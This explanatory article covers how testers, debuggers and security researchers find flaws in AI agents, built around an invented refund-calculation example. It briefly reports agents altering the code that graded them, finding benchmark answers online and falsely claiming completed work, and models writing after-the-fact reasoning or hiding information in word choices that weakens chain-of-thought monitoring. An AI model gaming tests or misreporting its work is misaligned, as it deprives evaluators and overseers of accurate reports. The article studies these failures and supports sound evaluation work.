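# How human experts find flaws in an AI agent's reasoning

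## What counts as a flaw in an AI agent's reasoning, and who looks for them?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to their results. Most current agents combine a language model, which produces text, with a surrounding program called a scaffold. The model outputs a request for a web search, a database query or a file change. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result, and the model produces the next request. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops of this kind that run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

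A trajectory is the full record of one such run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step contains four kinds of information: the model's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the action the agent takes, and what the environment returns. Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before or between its actions, and it is not always available. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent records, counts reasoning as part of a log only where the system explicitly exposes it.

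### The refund example

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a finance manager at an online shop asks an agent for last quarter's total refunds. The shop sells mostly in US dollars, with some sales in euros.

1. The agent writes a plan: find the refund records, select the right dates, add up the amounts.
2. It asks the database for the layout of the refund table. Each row has a date, an order number, an amount, a currency and a status.
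3. It requests every refund from July to September. The database returns 1,240 rows, of which 1,130 are in dollars and 110 in euros.
4. The agent writes that amounts in different currencies do not belong in one sum, and runs the query again for dollar refunds only.
5. It adds up the 1,130 rows and gets $84,300. It then writes a justification: the dates match the quarter, a single currency keeps the figures consistent, and the total is close to the previous quarter's.
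6. It tells the manager that refunds last quarter came to $84,300.

The euro refunds were worth about $9,900, so the manager should have received a figure near $94,200. The agent's total was about a tenth too low. Nothing crashed, every sentence the agent wrote sounds sensible, and its final message does not mention euros.

Real agents make mistakes of this sort. Kirgis and colleagues cite a benchmark in which customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. They found that every model sometimes gave answers that passed but had no traceable computation behind them, and sometimes falsely claimed to have completed the work.

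### Failure and fault

The wrong total in step 6 is a failure, which is observable wrong behaviour. The filter in step 4 is a fault, which is the underlying cause of a failure. "Flaw" can mean either.

The distinction comes from engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues place an error between a fault and a failure, and define it as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. In the refund run, the error is the incomplete set of rows that the agent carries from step 4 onwards. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to decide where the chain of causes stops. One investigator may stop at step 4. Another may blame the model's learned tendency to discard data that complicates a calculation, or a scaffold that offered no way to look up exchange rates. The request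 itself could also be the fault, since it did not specify what to do about euros. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a system can fail because its specification did not properly describe what it was for.

A fault that does no harm is called dormant. If the agent applied the same filter to a quarter with no euro refunds, for example, it would still report the right total.

People who diagnose an agent's failure have to distinguish the cause from the symptom. For *CUADebug* (2026), six trained researchers annotated failed runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their briefing covered the difference between the final symptom and the earliest mistake that caused it, and for each run they had to write down what the agent should have done at the step where that mistake occurred. The symptom can appear long after the mistake. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands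 an instruction in its first step but shows no visible sign of trouble until it falls into an infinite loop.

### Provoking, recognising and locating

Before anyone can fix the refund agent, someone has to trigger the failure, recognise it as a failure and find its cause. These tasks need different knowledge, and different people tend to do them.

Provoking a failure means giving the agent a task on which the fault has an effect. A tester whose sample data contain only dollar refunds could run the agent a hundred times and never see a wrong total. For AI systems, this is mainly the work of red-teamers, who look for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. It follows the practice through Cold War simulations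 to the US National Security Agency teams that probed classified systems in the 1980s.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming by expert teams at AI companies, by everyday users whose own circumstances bring out failures that experts overlook, and by language models that generate attacks automatically. Of the 228 published works reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 190 described automated approaches and 38 manual ones, though companies may well do more manual work than they publish.

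To recognise a failure, a tester needs an oracle, which is whatever they use to decide whether a result is right or wrong, including their own knowledge. Software researchers have worked on the oracle problem since the 1970s. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates it with a small program that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, the program returns "no". A tester who knows only that leap years are divisible by four will report a bug, but the program is right because a century year must also be divisible by 400.

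The error in the refund total is harder to spot because $84,300 is a plausible figure. A manager who remembers the euro business might object to it. An analyst who checks it by adding up the dollar rows again will confirm the wrong number, because the check repeats the mistake. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that oracles also differ between people, since one engineer's or user's idea of correct behaviour may not match another's. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which are useful for reaching a decision but sometimes wrong.

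People who read an agent's logs can catch failures that don't show in its final answer. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of these logs and compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. Documented cases include agents that found the benchmark's answers online and agents that altered the code that graded them, both of which can earn a passing score.

The same people who read trajectories, usually developers or evaluators, are the first to look for the cause. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which evaluation results flag some failed runs, and practitioners inspect a few of the records and form hypotheses. This routine can miss a run like the refund example, because nobody has a reason to open the record unless someone flags the total.

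Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations to find causes of its behaviour that can't be determined from the trajectory. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts a study in which the AI company Anthropic traced these computations in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had produced a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had already been given. The researchers could see this in the map of internal influences but not in the text. In the refund run, a careful reader can point to step 4 without such tools, but finding out whether the model dropped the euro rows for the reason it wrote down requires examining its internal computations.

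### Why studies of other professions matter

Few studies directly observe experts probing agents. The most substantial exception here is an experiment in which Park and colleagues had 71 people probe a shopping agent with and without AI assistance. *AgentStepper* (2026) asked people to read trajectories and find bugs, but it had only twelve participants, all students or doctoral candidates. Much of the other evidence comes from interviews. *XAgen* (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners in one multinational company, and *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 AI practitioners, partly because researchers have trouble getting access to observe the work. Interviews record what people remember and choose to tell about their methods, which may differ from what they do.

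Interpretability has the same gap. *PatchLens* (2026) says that almost all evidence about how users read its output comes from older kinds of explanation tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes testing how well people identify the cause of a model's error with and without an explanation, and notes that human studies are usually expensive. Practitioners know a good deal about reading agent logs. But much of this knowledge is in blog posts and internal reports, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluation bodies.

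People in other professions have done the same three tasks for decades, and researchers have studied their work through observation and experiment. Software testers often do exploratory testing, where they learn about the software, design tests and run them all at once, without writing test cases in advance. A red-teamer who adjusts each prompt to the last reply works in a very similar way. People debugging a program start from a failure and work backwards through a record of what the program did. Huo and colleagues describe the trajectory as the equivalent record for an agent. Security researchers look for weaknesses in systems too large to read in full. Usability evaluators judge products for which no formula defines a good result. Studies of their work gave rise to the term "evaluator effect", which means that different people evaluating the same system with the same method report different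 problems.

Applying these findings to agents is an inference, stronger for some findings than for others. Findings about people should carry over best, because there is little reason to think that testers drop their habits when the program under test is an AI. One such habit is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or give extra weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. Another is a preference for positive tests, which try cases where the expected result should occur according to the tester's hypothesis or the specification. An example is asking the refund agent about an all-dollar quarter to confirm that it adds correctly. Findings that depend on the software, such as where faults cluster in ordinary code, are a weaker guide and may not apply well to agents. The same is true of how many testers it takes to reach a given coverage, the share of relevant situations or of existing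 flaws that an exercise has reached.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents vary from run to run. Sediqin and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions, and 18 to 46% of tasks, depending on the model, had more than one outcome (pass, partial success or failure). Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairing averages. The steps an agent takes can vary as well as the result, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the two separately.

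For a tester, this means that a flaw occurs at some rate. If an agent makes a certain mistake in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the refund agent drops the euro rows one time in five, a single test misses the flaw 80% of the time, and five tests all miss it about 33% of the time. Testers know intermittent bugs from ordinary software, but flaws in agents are normally intermittent.

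Agents also often lack a full specification. Barr, Harman and colleagues report in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that most industrial software testers have no formal specification either and must check behaviour by hand. But a conventional refund report would at least contain a fixed rule about currencies, whereas the agent had only one sentence from a manager. Huo and colleagues add that the same request to an agent can have several acceptable answers, and that acceptability can depend on who is asking. An accountant who handles only the dollar books might have wanted exactly $84,300. There is also no accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Programmers can count the lines of code that their tests have executed, but no comparable measure is accepted for an agent's choices of tool or lines of reasoning.

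The deepest difference is that the reasoning text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways this happens. A model may settle on an answer and then compose reasons for it. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words do not reflect the computation. Or it may encode information in word choices that an ordinary reader cannot detect. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reading the reasoning text was substantially less effective for monitoring its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than for monitoring earlier models. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than past models, though its text remained legible and informative. Outsiders may not see the raw text at all, because developers have reasons to withhold it,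 including the risk that competitors will train on it.

Someone debugging a program can usually trust that if an execution trace shows a line of code ran, it ran. The tool calls in a trajectory are about as reliable, so the dollars-only query in step 4 certainly took place. The sentence explaining that query is less reliable. The model may have left out the euros because it had no exchange rate, then produced the principle about mixing currencies afterwards. If so, a developer who believed the explanation would write the agent a new instruction about currencies without supplying the missing exchange rate.

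## How do testers find failures without a script?

Testers who check software by hand can work with or without a script. A script is a set of test cases written in advance, each with the steps to follow and the result to expect. The tester carries out the steps and reports any result that differs. Exploratory testers work without a script, and people who probe AI agents often have to do the same.

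### The exploratory loop

Itkonen (2011), in *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, drew together the definitions that practitioners use. The tester has a general mission instead of step-by-step instructions, earlier results guide later tests, and success depends on the tester's own knowledge and skill. In order, the work goes like this:

1. The tester takes on a mission, such as finding out whether the refund agent's figures can be trusted.
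2. They choose a test that seems likely to teach them something.
3. They run it and compare the result with whatever they know or expect.
4. They revise their picture of how the system works and where it might be weak.
5. They use the new picture to choose the next test, then return to step 3.

Suppose a tester asks the refund agent for last quarter's total, gets $84,300 and sees nothing wrong. To find out how the agent handles single records, the tester then asks for the quarter's largest refund, and the agent reports one of €640. The earlier answer mentioned only dollars, so the tester asks how much of the $84,300 came from euro refunds and learns that none of it did. The tester next tries a quarter with heavy euro sales to see how large the error can get. A tester following the scripted instruction "ask for the total and check that it is a dollar amount" would have passed the first answer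 and moved on.

In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Michael Bolton, who teaches exploratory testing, describes scripted and exploratory work as two ends of a scale. A tester can work from a list of prepared tests and still leave it to follow an interesting result, or rerun a test with different data. The main difference is how soon a discovery affects what the tester does next. Exploratory testers can act on it at once, while strictly scripted testers must wait for someone to write new test cases.

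Testing without a script can still be orderly. Itkonen watched 11 practitioners at work and identified 22 testing practices. Several were close to textbook techniques, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range. Textbooks present these techniques as ways to write test cases, but the practitioners used them as they tested.

### What testers know when they recognise a failure

*The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2012) offers the closest look at how exploratory testers recognise failures. For this field study, the researchers filmed eight professionals in four software organisations during 12 testing sessions, each lasting between 1 and 2.5 hours. The testers did their normal work and thought aloud while an observer sat beside them. Their products included programs for structural engineers and for companies that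 run energy networks. Only three worked mainly in testing or quality assurance. The others were experts in the software or in the field it served.

The testers recognised 88 different failures, and the researchers judged which kind of knowledge had mattered most for each:

- For 41 failures it was knowledge of the system, meaning how its features work, how they affect each other and how they have failed before.
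- For 27 it was generic software knowledge. These were crashes, error messages and garbled layouts that most software professionals would notice.
- For 20 it was domain knowledge, which covers the subject the software deals with and the way its users work.

The researchers gave each failure one label, although recognising many of the domain failures also took some knowledge of the system. Incorrect results, like the refund total, made up 45% of the domain failures and 20% of the system failures, but only 4% of the generic ones.

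Testers used their knowledge in two ways, most often as an oracle, meaning a way to judge whether the software's behavior was correct. One tester of engineering software noticed that a filter was using the wrong part number to choose which parts of a model to display. The filter ran without error, and the tester said it "works technically correctly, but not as desired". The tester knew from long experience in the field which number the filter should use, and thought a novice would have trouble spotting the problem.

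At other times, testers used what they knew to design tests that could provoke a failure, not only to recognise one. One tester knew that customers sometimes had to upgrade the software mid-project, even though the company did not officially support this. The tester saved a complex model in the old version and opened it in the new one. The failure was obvious, but a tester who didn't know about those customers would have had little reason to try this test.

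Testers often knew that a result was wrong without knowing what the right one was. They relied on what testing specialists call consistency heuristics, rules of thumb for comparing a product with its own past behaviour, with similar products or with what users expect. One tester saw that a new feature lacked the cross-reference links found in every similar feature of the product. Another saw an empty date printed as 1 January 1970 in a report and recognised a fault seen before in other parts of the system. Itkonen and colleagues connect this to the older idea of a partial oracle, which can rule out some wrong answers but can't supply the correct one.

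Few of the failures needed an elaborate test. About 53% of all failures, and 80% of domain failures, were visible straight away or appeared after a single triggering condition. Itkonen and colleagues take this as support for having domain experts test software even if they have little training in testing. They also raise the possibility that easy failures draw attention away from harder ones.

### Failures outside the tester's focus

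Of the 88 failures, 18 had nothing to do with the feature the tester had set out to test. Itkonen and colleagues call these windfall failures. Testers came across them while preparing data, following a hunch or investigating some other problem. Most were unexpected error messages, or functions that did something extra or something wrong. The testers recognised 11 through generic knowledge, seven through knowledge of the system and none mainly through domain knowledge.

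The researchers hypothesize that windfalls are a major reason why exploratory testing is efficient. If this holds for agents, testers would benefit from looking beyond the answer they asked for. Someone who opens the refund agent's trajectory only to check the dates could notice that the database returned 1,240 rows and the agent added up 1,130. Extending the hypothesis to agents is fairly safe, since windfalls depend on the tester looking around and not on how the software is built.

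The proportions describe these 12 sessions and aren't estimates for testing in general. Managers picked the eight people as good testers, and many of the testers said they found more problems than usual while the researcher was watching. One researcher did most of the analysis, and nobody checked what became of the reported failures.

### Does it help to write the tests first?

The field study had no scripted group, so it can't show whether the testers would have done better with test cases. Three experiments compared testing with and without test cases, and all three used the text editor jEdit with extra faults planted in it.

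In the first, which Itkonen ran with two colleagues in 2007, 79 students each tested the editor in two 90-minute sessions. They explored freely in one session and used test cases they had written in the other. On average they found 7.04 defects by exploring and 6.37 with test cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also filed twice as many false reports with test cases, such as duplicates and descriptions of defects that did not exist.

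Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) found a far more lopsided result in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*. The 24 practitioners and 46 students each used only one of the approaches, for 90 minutes. The exploratory testers found 8.34 defects on average, and the scripted testers found 1.83. The researchers also graded defects by how many inputs had to combine to trigger them. Of the hardest defects, those needing three or more inputs, the exploratory testers found 30 and the scripted testers found 2, although another breakdown in the same paper lists none for the scripted testers.

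Much of the gap between these results comes from whether the time limit included writing the test cases. The students in 2007 wrote theirs before the session, which took about seven hours on average, and then had the full 90 minutes to run them. Afzal and colleagues made their scripted testers write and run the test cases within the same 90 minutes. Counting the writing time, the 2007 students spent about 8.5 hours on scripted testing and found slightly fewer defects than they did in 90 minutes of exploring.

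Itkonen and Mäntylä's *Are Test Cases Needed?* (2013) repeated the 2007 experiment with 51 students and no time limit. This time the students found slightly more defects with test cases (6.06) than without (5.47), but the difference was again not significant. Scripted testing took 19.47 hours, including 14.12 hours to write the test cases, while exploratory testing took 4.58 hours.

| Experiment | People | Hours exploring | Hours scripted, with writing | Defects found exploring | Defects found scripted |
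|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, writing time not limited | 79 students | 1.5 | about 8.5 | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| 2013 replication, no time limit | 51 students | 4.58 | 19.47 | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| 2014, equal total time | 24 practitioners, 46 students | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.34 | 1.83 |

In the replication, students found 1.49 defects per hour by exploring and 0.33 per hour with test cases, a ratio of about 4.5. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, the ratio between the two groups was 4.6. The match is probably this close partly by luck, since the people and the tested features differed. Still, the experiments agree much better than their headline numbers do. Testers found about as many defects either way when they had as long as they needed to write test cases, but when time was short, the writing used up time they could have spent testing.

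Itkonen and Mäntylä therefore propose that time pressure hurts scripted testing more than exploratory testing. They cite a similar finding from accounting, where structured procedures helped 179 auditors less as time pressure rose.

Counting the defects found in one round of testing misses some benefits of test cases. A team can rerun them after every change to the software, so the effort of writing them is spread over many runs, and a manager can see what they cover. In the replication, students felt that they had covered the features better with test cases. Some students got lost while exploring and did not know what to test next, and many found that keeping a log interrupted their work. Students who spent longer running test cases found more defects, but those who spent longer exploring did not.

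Exploring agents without a script saves less time than these hours suggest, because the students wrote every test case by hand and a language model can now draft such cases in minutes. Repetition also matters more for agents because their flaws are intermittent. A tester who stumbles on the missing euros has to repeat the request to learn how often it happens, and a written test case helps with that.

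### Bolton's objections to the 2007 experiment

Bolton liked the conclusion of the 2007 experiment but thought the design too weak to support it. Bolton complained that the paper mentions the seven hours of preparation only on the eighth of its ten pages, and that 63 of the students had never tested software before. Bolton compared the experiment to a study of novice jugglers, who would drop about as many objects whether they were juggling balls or knives. The students also had no specific training in exploratory methods, as far as Bolton could tell from the paper, and nobody had watched them work or asked how they chose their tests.

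Later work addresses some of this. According to Itkonen and Mäntylä, the students in both of their experiments had the same training, including a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing. That is more training than Bolton assumed, but a lecture is hardly enough to make someone skilled. The practitioners in Afzal and colleagues' experiment had about four years of testing experience on average, and they too did better by exploring, finding a median of 9 defects, compared with 2.5 for scripted testing. The field study supplied the direct observation Bolton had asked for, but it took place in different companies and had no comparison group.

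None of the three experiments gave experienced testers unlimited time, so they don't resolve Bolton's main doubt. In all three, testers wrote the test cases they ran, so the results don't cover the common arrangement in which one person writes the script and another follows it.

### Failures that testers see but do not recognise

A tester can trigger a visible failure and still miss it. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) describes an experiment in which 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for 34 faults in four small programs. The researchers distinguished between faults that a test had made observable and faults that the tester had noticed and reported. According to Itkonen and colleagues, participants recognised only 70% of the observable failures.

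If the refund agent drops the euro rows in one run out of five, and a tester recognises the wrong total 70% of the time, the tester has a 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, chance of finding the flaw in a single test. If they run five tests, they have about a 47% chance of missing it in all of them, compared with 33% for a tester who never overlooks a wrong total. Even the 47% is optimistic, because it assumes that the tester has an independent 70% chance of recognising the error each time it appears. A tester who doesn't know that the shop sells in euros may miss it every time.

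Knowing both the subject and the tool seems to help testers most. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) asked 30 accountants and 30 business students to check six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. On average, participants found only about 55% of the errors, though the researchers considered them simple and conspicuous. People who knew both accounting and spreadsheet software found the most errors in the least time. The accountants were better than the students at finding accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding mistakes in formulas.

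### What would reveal the wrong refund total?

Generic software knowledge would not help a tester with the $84,300 refund total, since the agent neither crashed nor returned an error. The tester would need domain knowledge, namely that the shop sells in euros and that a finance manager who asks for total refunds normally wants every currency included. It would also help to know that the refund table has a currency column and that the agent writes its own queries, so it can narrow a search without being asked. An engineer without the domain knowledge might see the dollars-only query and find the agent's reason for it convincing, while a manager who knew only the business might suspect the total but not know where to look. The spreadsheet results suggest that someone with both kinds of knowledge would do best. This inference is fairly strong because those participants did a task similar to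 checking a refund total.

Consistency heuristics could help or mislead, depending on the comparison. The agent noted that its total was close to the previous quarter's, and the same check might reassure a tester. But if the agent leaves out euros every quarter, its totals will all be too low and still agree with each other. A statement from the company that processes the shop's payments would be a better comparison, because it doesn't depend on the agent. The tester could also ask for the number of refunds in each currency. They wouldn't need an exchange rate to see that a total without 110 of the refunds must be too low.

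Someone who knows the business could provoke the failure by picking a quarter with unusually high euro sales. If half of the refunds by value were in euros, the agent's total would be half the correct figure, and even a tester with only a rough idea of the business might notice.

Knowledge of the system is probably less useful for testing agents than for testing ordinary software. The testers in the field study could treat an unexplained change in behaviour as a sign of failure, because their software normally did the same thing each time. An agent may take a different route to the same answer on every run, and its developer may replace the underlying model from one week to the next. A change in behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a failure, and what a tester has learned about how the agent behaves may soon be out of date.

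## How do debuggers and security researchers decide where to look?

A manager who notices that $84,300 is too low still doesn't know why. Debuggers also start with a failure whose cause they don't know. Security researchers often start with only a program and a suspicion that it has weaknesses. Neither group can inspect everything. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) gave professional programmers two programs with 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code, and a typical explanation of a bug referred to ten statements.

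Experts use cues to rank the places where a fault might be and the possible explanations for it. They start with the most promising and leave much of the rest unchecked. This saves a lot of time when the cues are good, but experts may overlook a fault that has no familiar cue.

### From gathering information to recognising a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In 2018, Daniel Votipka and colleagues published interviews with 25 people who look for vulnerabilities. Some were testers, who examine software before its release, and others were hackers, who examine it afterwards. Both groups followed much the same process. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, describe its steps and add one of their own at the start, which is choosing a target. After that, the researcher's work goes like this:

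1. They gather information about the program, including its known flaws and any earlier security research.
2. They learn how the program works by installing it, using it as intended and reading about its design.
3. They work out its attack surface, meaning all the ways in which outside input can reach it.
4. They explore by varying the inputs, often with automated tools.
5. They decide whether any odd behaviour they have provoked is a vulnerability.
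6. They report it to people who can fix it.

When they hit an obstacle, they go back to learning about the program and look for another way in.

Testers and hackers followed the same process but got different results, largely because their experience differed. At step 5, someone who has worked on many kinds of software and seen many kinds of vulnerability has more to compare an odd result with.

These steps should apply to agents with little change, because none of them depends on how the software works inside. But an agent's attack surface is harder to map. For the refund agent, it includes the manager's question and everything the database returns, since the model reads both as text.

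### The cues experts use

Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its original source code. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) covers 16 of them, all with at least three years of experience. They retraced how they had analysed a recent program, all but one while sharing their screen. They had started with an overview, scanned the parts that looked promising, and then run small experiments to answer specific questions. They then returned to scanning with better questions based on the answers.

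For the overview, 15 of the 16 participants listed the program's text strings and its calls to outside functions. One saw a pop-up saying that the free version had limited features, and searched the code for that text because the licence check was probably nearby. While scanning, the participants looked for what researchers call beacons, familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code does. Another participant was reading a function line by line when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51. He guessed that it was setting up a deck of cards and stopped reading. Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines one by one.

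When the reverse engineers couldn't tell from experience where to look, they used simple rules. One started with the largest functions. Another skipped any function that the program called from a hundred places, because it was probably a routine error check.

Votipka and colleagues connect this behaviour to recognition-primed decision-making, a theory that the psychologist Gary Klein and others developed partly by studying firefighters. According to the theory, experts recognise that a situation resembles earlier ones and act on that, without comparing many options. The retraced sessions fit the theory, but the participants already knew how their searches had ended, so they may have left out some dead ends even though the researchers asked for them.

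Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, asked twelve professionals who attack systems at their owners' request how they choose what to test. Many of the twelve called it intuition at first. The interviewers asked follow-up questions and got more specific cues:

| Cue | Professionals who mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 12 | A mistake the tester used to make as a programmer |
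| Technology | 11 | An application written in PHP, a language with a poor reputation for security |
| Features | 10 | A function for uploading files |
| Unexpected behaviour | 9 | A database error after the tester types a quotation mark |
| Intuition | 8 | An operation that looks "fishy" for no stated reason |
| Cost to an attacker | 7 | A server without updates, which is easier to attack than an obscure protocol |
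| Familiarity with the client | 4 | A problem the same customer has had before |

These are cues that people remembered using, and the study did not measure how well they worked. Happe and Cito warn of survivorship bias. Testers may find vulnerabilities where they habitually look and never learn about many others elsewhere. A discovery also draws more attention to the same area, which often leads to more discoveries there. An agent tester who once caught a currency error could similarly keep testing currencies and neglect dates.

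### What experts skip

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) recorded where reverse engineers looked. The 72 participants solved two puzzles on a website that blurred all of a program's code except the block under the mouse pointer. A block is a short run of instructions that the computer executes together. The puzzles had 155 blocks, of which 94 mattered to the solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped only 6. Experts also took less than two seconds to dismiss about 22% of the blocks they opened.

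The order in which people explored the program seemed to matter less. Some worked forwards from the start and others backwards from the message they were trying to trigger, but Mantovani and colleagues found no strategy that was significantly faster. Only novices went through the functions in the order listed on screen.

The researchers defined their groups partly by solving time. Everyone in the expert group had finished both puzzles within 172 minutes, so the experts' speed is not a finding. The number of skipped blocks is more informative, although it describes fast solvers as much as experienced ones.

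People who read trajectories probably also get faster by learning what to skip, because this depends more on human recognition than on the material. It's less certain that they skip the right things. Compiled code contains recurring structures that mean much the same thing from one program to the next, but in a trajectory, the reasoning around a mistaken step can read as smoothly as the reasoning around a good one. A reader who relied on tone could easily skim past the refund agent's filter, but could still catch it by noticing the drop in the number of rows.

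### Is a lead worth following?

Information foraging theory compares a person searching for information to an animal searching for food. Cues such as a function's name or an error message have a "scent", meaning they hint at what the searcher will find by following them. The searcher follows a cue if the expected value of what it leads to is high compared with the effort of getting there. Lawrance and colleagues used the theory to describe how programmers move through code when debugging.

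Suppose a developer has two ways to investigate the refund total. Reading the agent's database queries takes 2 minutes and has a 30% chance of revealing the cause. Rebuilding the total from payment records takes 60 minutes and has a 60% chance. If finding the cause is worth 200 minutes of the developer's time, the expected values are 60 and 120 minutes. Dividing each by the minutes the check takes gives 30 and 2, so the developer should read the queries first.

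Nosco and colleagues use a related formula to choose targets for security research:

*P* = (*L* × *V*) − (*T* × *S*)

Here *P* is the expected profit, *L* the likelihood of success, *V* its value, *T* the time needed and *S* the skill required. If both leads on the refund total need the same skill (*S* = 1), the queries score 58 and the payment records score 60, which reverses the order. Subtraction is reasonable for choosing a single project, but division is better for ordering a series of leads, because a two-minute check that fails leaves nearly all the time for the next one. Nobody debugging a program knows these probabilities, and the theory doesn't require people to do the calculation.

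Security researchers often pick one piece of software and study it for a long time before they see any sign of success. Nosco and colleagues tested an alternative of trying many targets and quickly giving up on difficult ones. Twelve US Cyber Command staff worked in two teams of six. For four days, one team studied two programs in depth while the other chose freely from about a thousand. Then the teams swapped methods. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, did most of the bug-finding. The participants mainly wrote the code that connects a fuzzer to a program.

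The researchers later ran everything the teams had built in three 24-hour trials. They found 2 to 4 distinct bugs per trial with work from the in-depth weeks and 23 to 49 with work from the broad weeks. But a thousand programs contain more bugs than two programs do, and the two were harder than average. Nosco and colleagues accept both points and argue that they are why searching broadly is worthwhile. The two team leaders were also investigators on the study.

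This moderately supports skimming many trajectories before studying one closely. The broad method worked because fuzzers kept searching after people had moved on, and a team testing agents would need something similar, such as automatic repeats of each task. A quick look would also miss flaws that take days to understand, which matters if one of them is dangerous.

### Testing guesses about a known failure

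Someone debugging a program usually has a guess about the cause. They work out what else would be true if the guess were right, and check. If the refund agent had used the wrong dates, some of its rows would fall outside July to September. None do, so that guess is wrong. If the agent had left out some rows, it would have added up fewer than 1,240 amounts, and the trajectory shows it added up 1,130.

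Earlier research on programmers, which Votipka and colleagues review, supports this account. Programmers form hypotheses from the patterns they recognise. They then test each hypothesis by reading the code line by line, running it on chosen inputs or looking for patterns that contradict the hypothesis. The method is less reliable when people test only the hypothesis they favour.

Böhme and colleagues asked eleven professional software engineers and one researcher to work on 27 real bugs in find and grep, two widely used programs that search for files and text. For each bug, the participants received a short report and a failing test, then described the steps they had taken to understand it.

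Their starting point depended on the type of failure. For crashes, they often worked backwards from the place where the program stopped (55 of 137 responses). For infinite loops, which have no such place, they mostly followed the program forwards (26 of 45). They also often worked forwards when the program ran but produced the wrong result (112 of 270), since the fault could be far from the line that printed the output.

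Some participants changed the failing test until it passed, then compared the two runs. A developer could do this with the refund agent by choosing a quarter without euro sales. The agent might apply the same filter, but it would remove no rows, whereas in the failing run it removes 110.

Unlike the security professionals, participants in the study by Böhme and colleagues rarely relied on past experience. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted experience only when someone drew on an earlier fix, and the participants were new to both programs.

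Wrong first guesses helped make some bugs very hard to diagnose. In one case, grep crashed far from where it had corrupted its own memory. Three of the four bugs that participants found hardest to diagnose needed a change to only one line. *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020), an interview study, reports that experienced reverse engineers had difficulty managing hypotheses and organising their results. A list of guesses, with the evidence against each, would probably help people reading long trajectories too.

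### Halving a run of 64 steps

A developer can sometimes find a fault without a good guess about where it is. If they can tell whether the agent's work is still correct at a given point, they can check the middle of the run and rule out half of the steps. They repeat this until one step remains.

Imagine a longer version of the refund run, with 64 steps and a mistake at step 41. The developer checks the agent's data after these steps:

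1. After step 32 the data are correct, so the mistake is in steps 33 to 64.
2. After step 48 they are wrong, which leaves steps 33 to 48.
3. After step 40 they are correct, which leaves steps 41 to 48.
4. After step 44 they are wrong, which leaves steps 41 to 44.
5. After step 42 they are wrong, which leaves steps 41 and 42.
6. After step 41 they are wrong, so the mistake is at step 41.

Six checks are enough because 2⁶ = 64. Someone checking every step from the beginning would need 41 checks. The advantage grows with the length of the run, and 1,000 steps need about ten checks.

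Programmers narrow down failures step by step, though not always this neatly. In Böhme and colleagues' study, participants used manual versions of narrowing techniques that researchers had automated years earlier.

Halving assumes that the data are correct up to some step and wrong from then on. Agents can break this assumption by correcting themselves. If an agent makes a mistake at step 30, repairs it at step 35 and makes a different one at step 50, a developer who checks the data after step 32 will search the earlier steps and find the mistake at step 30, which did not affect the final answer.

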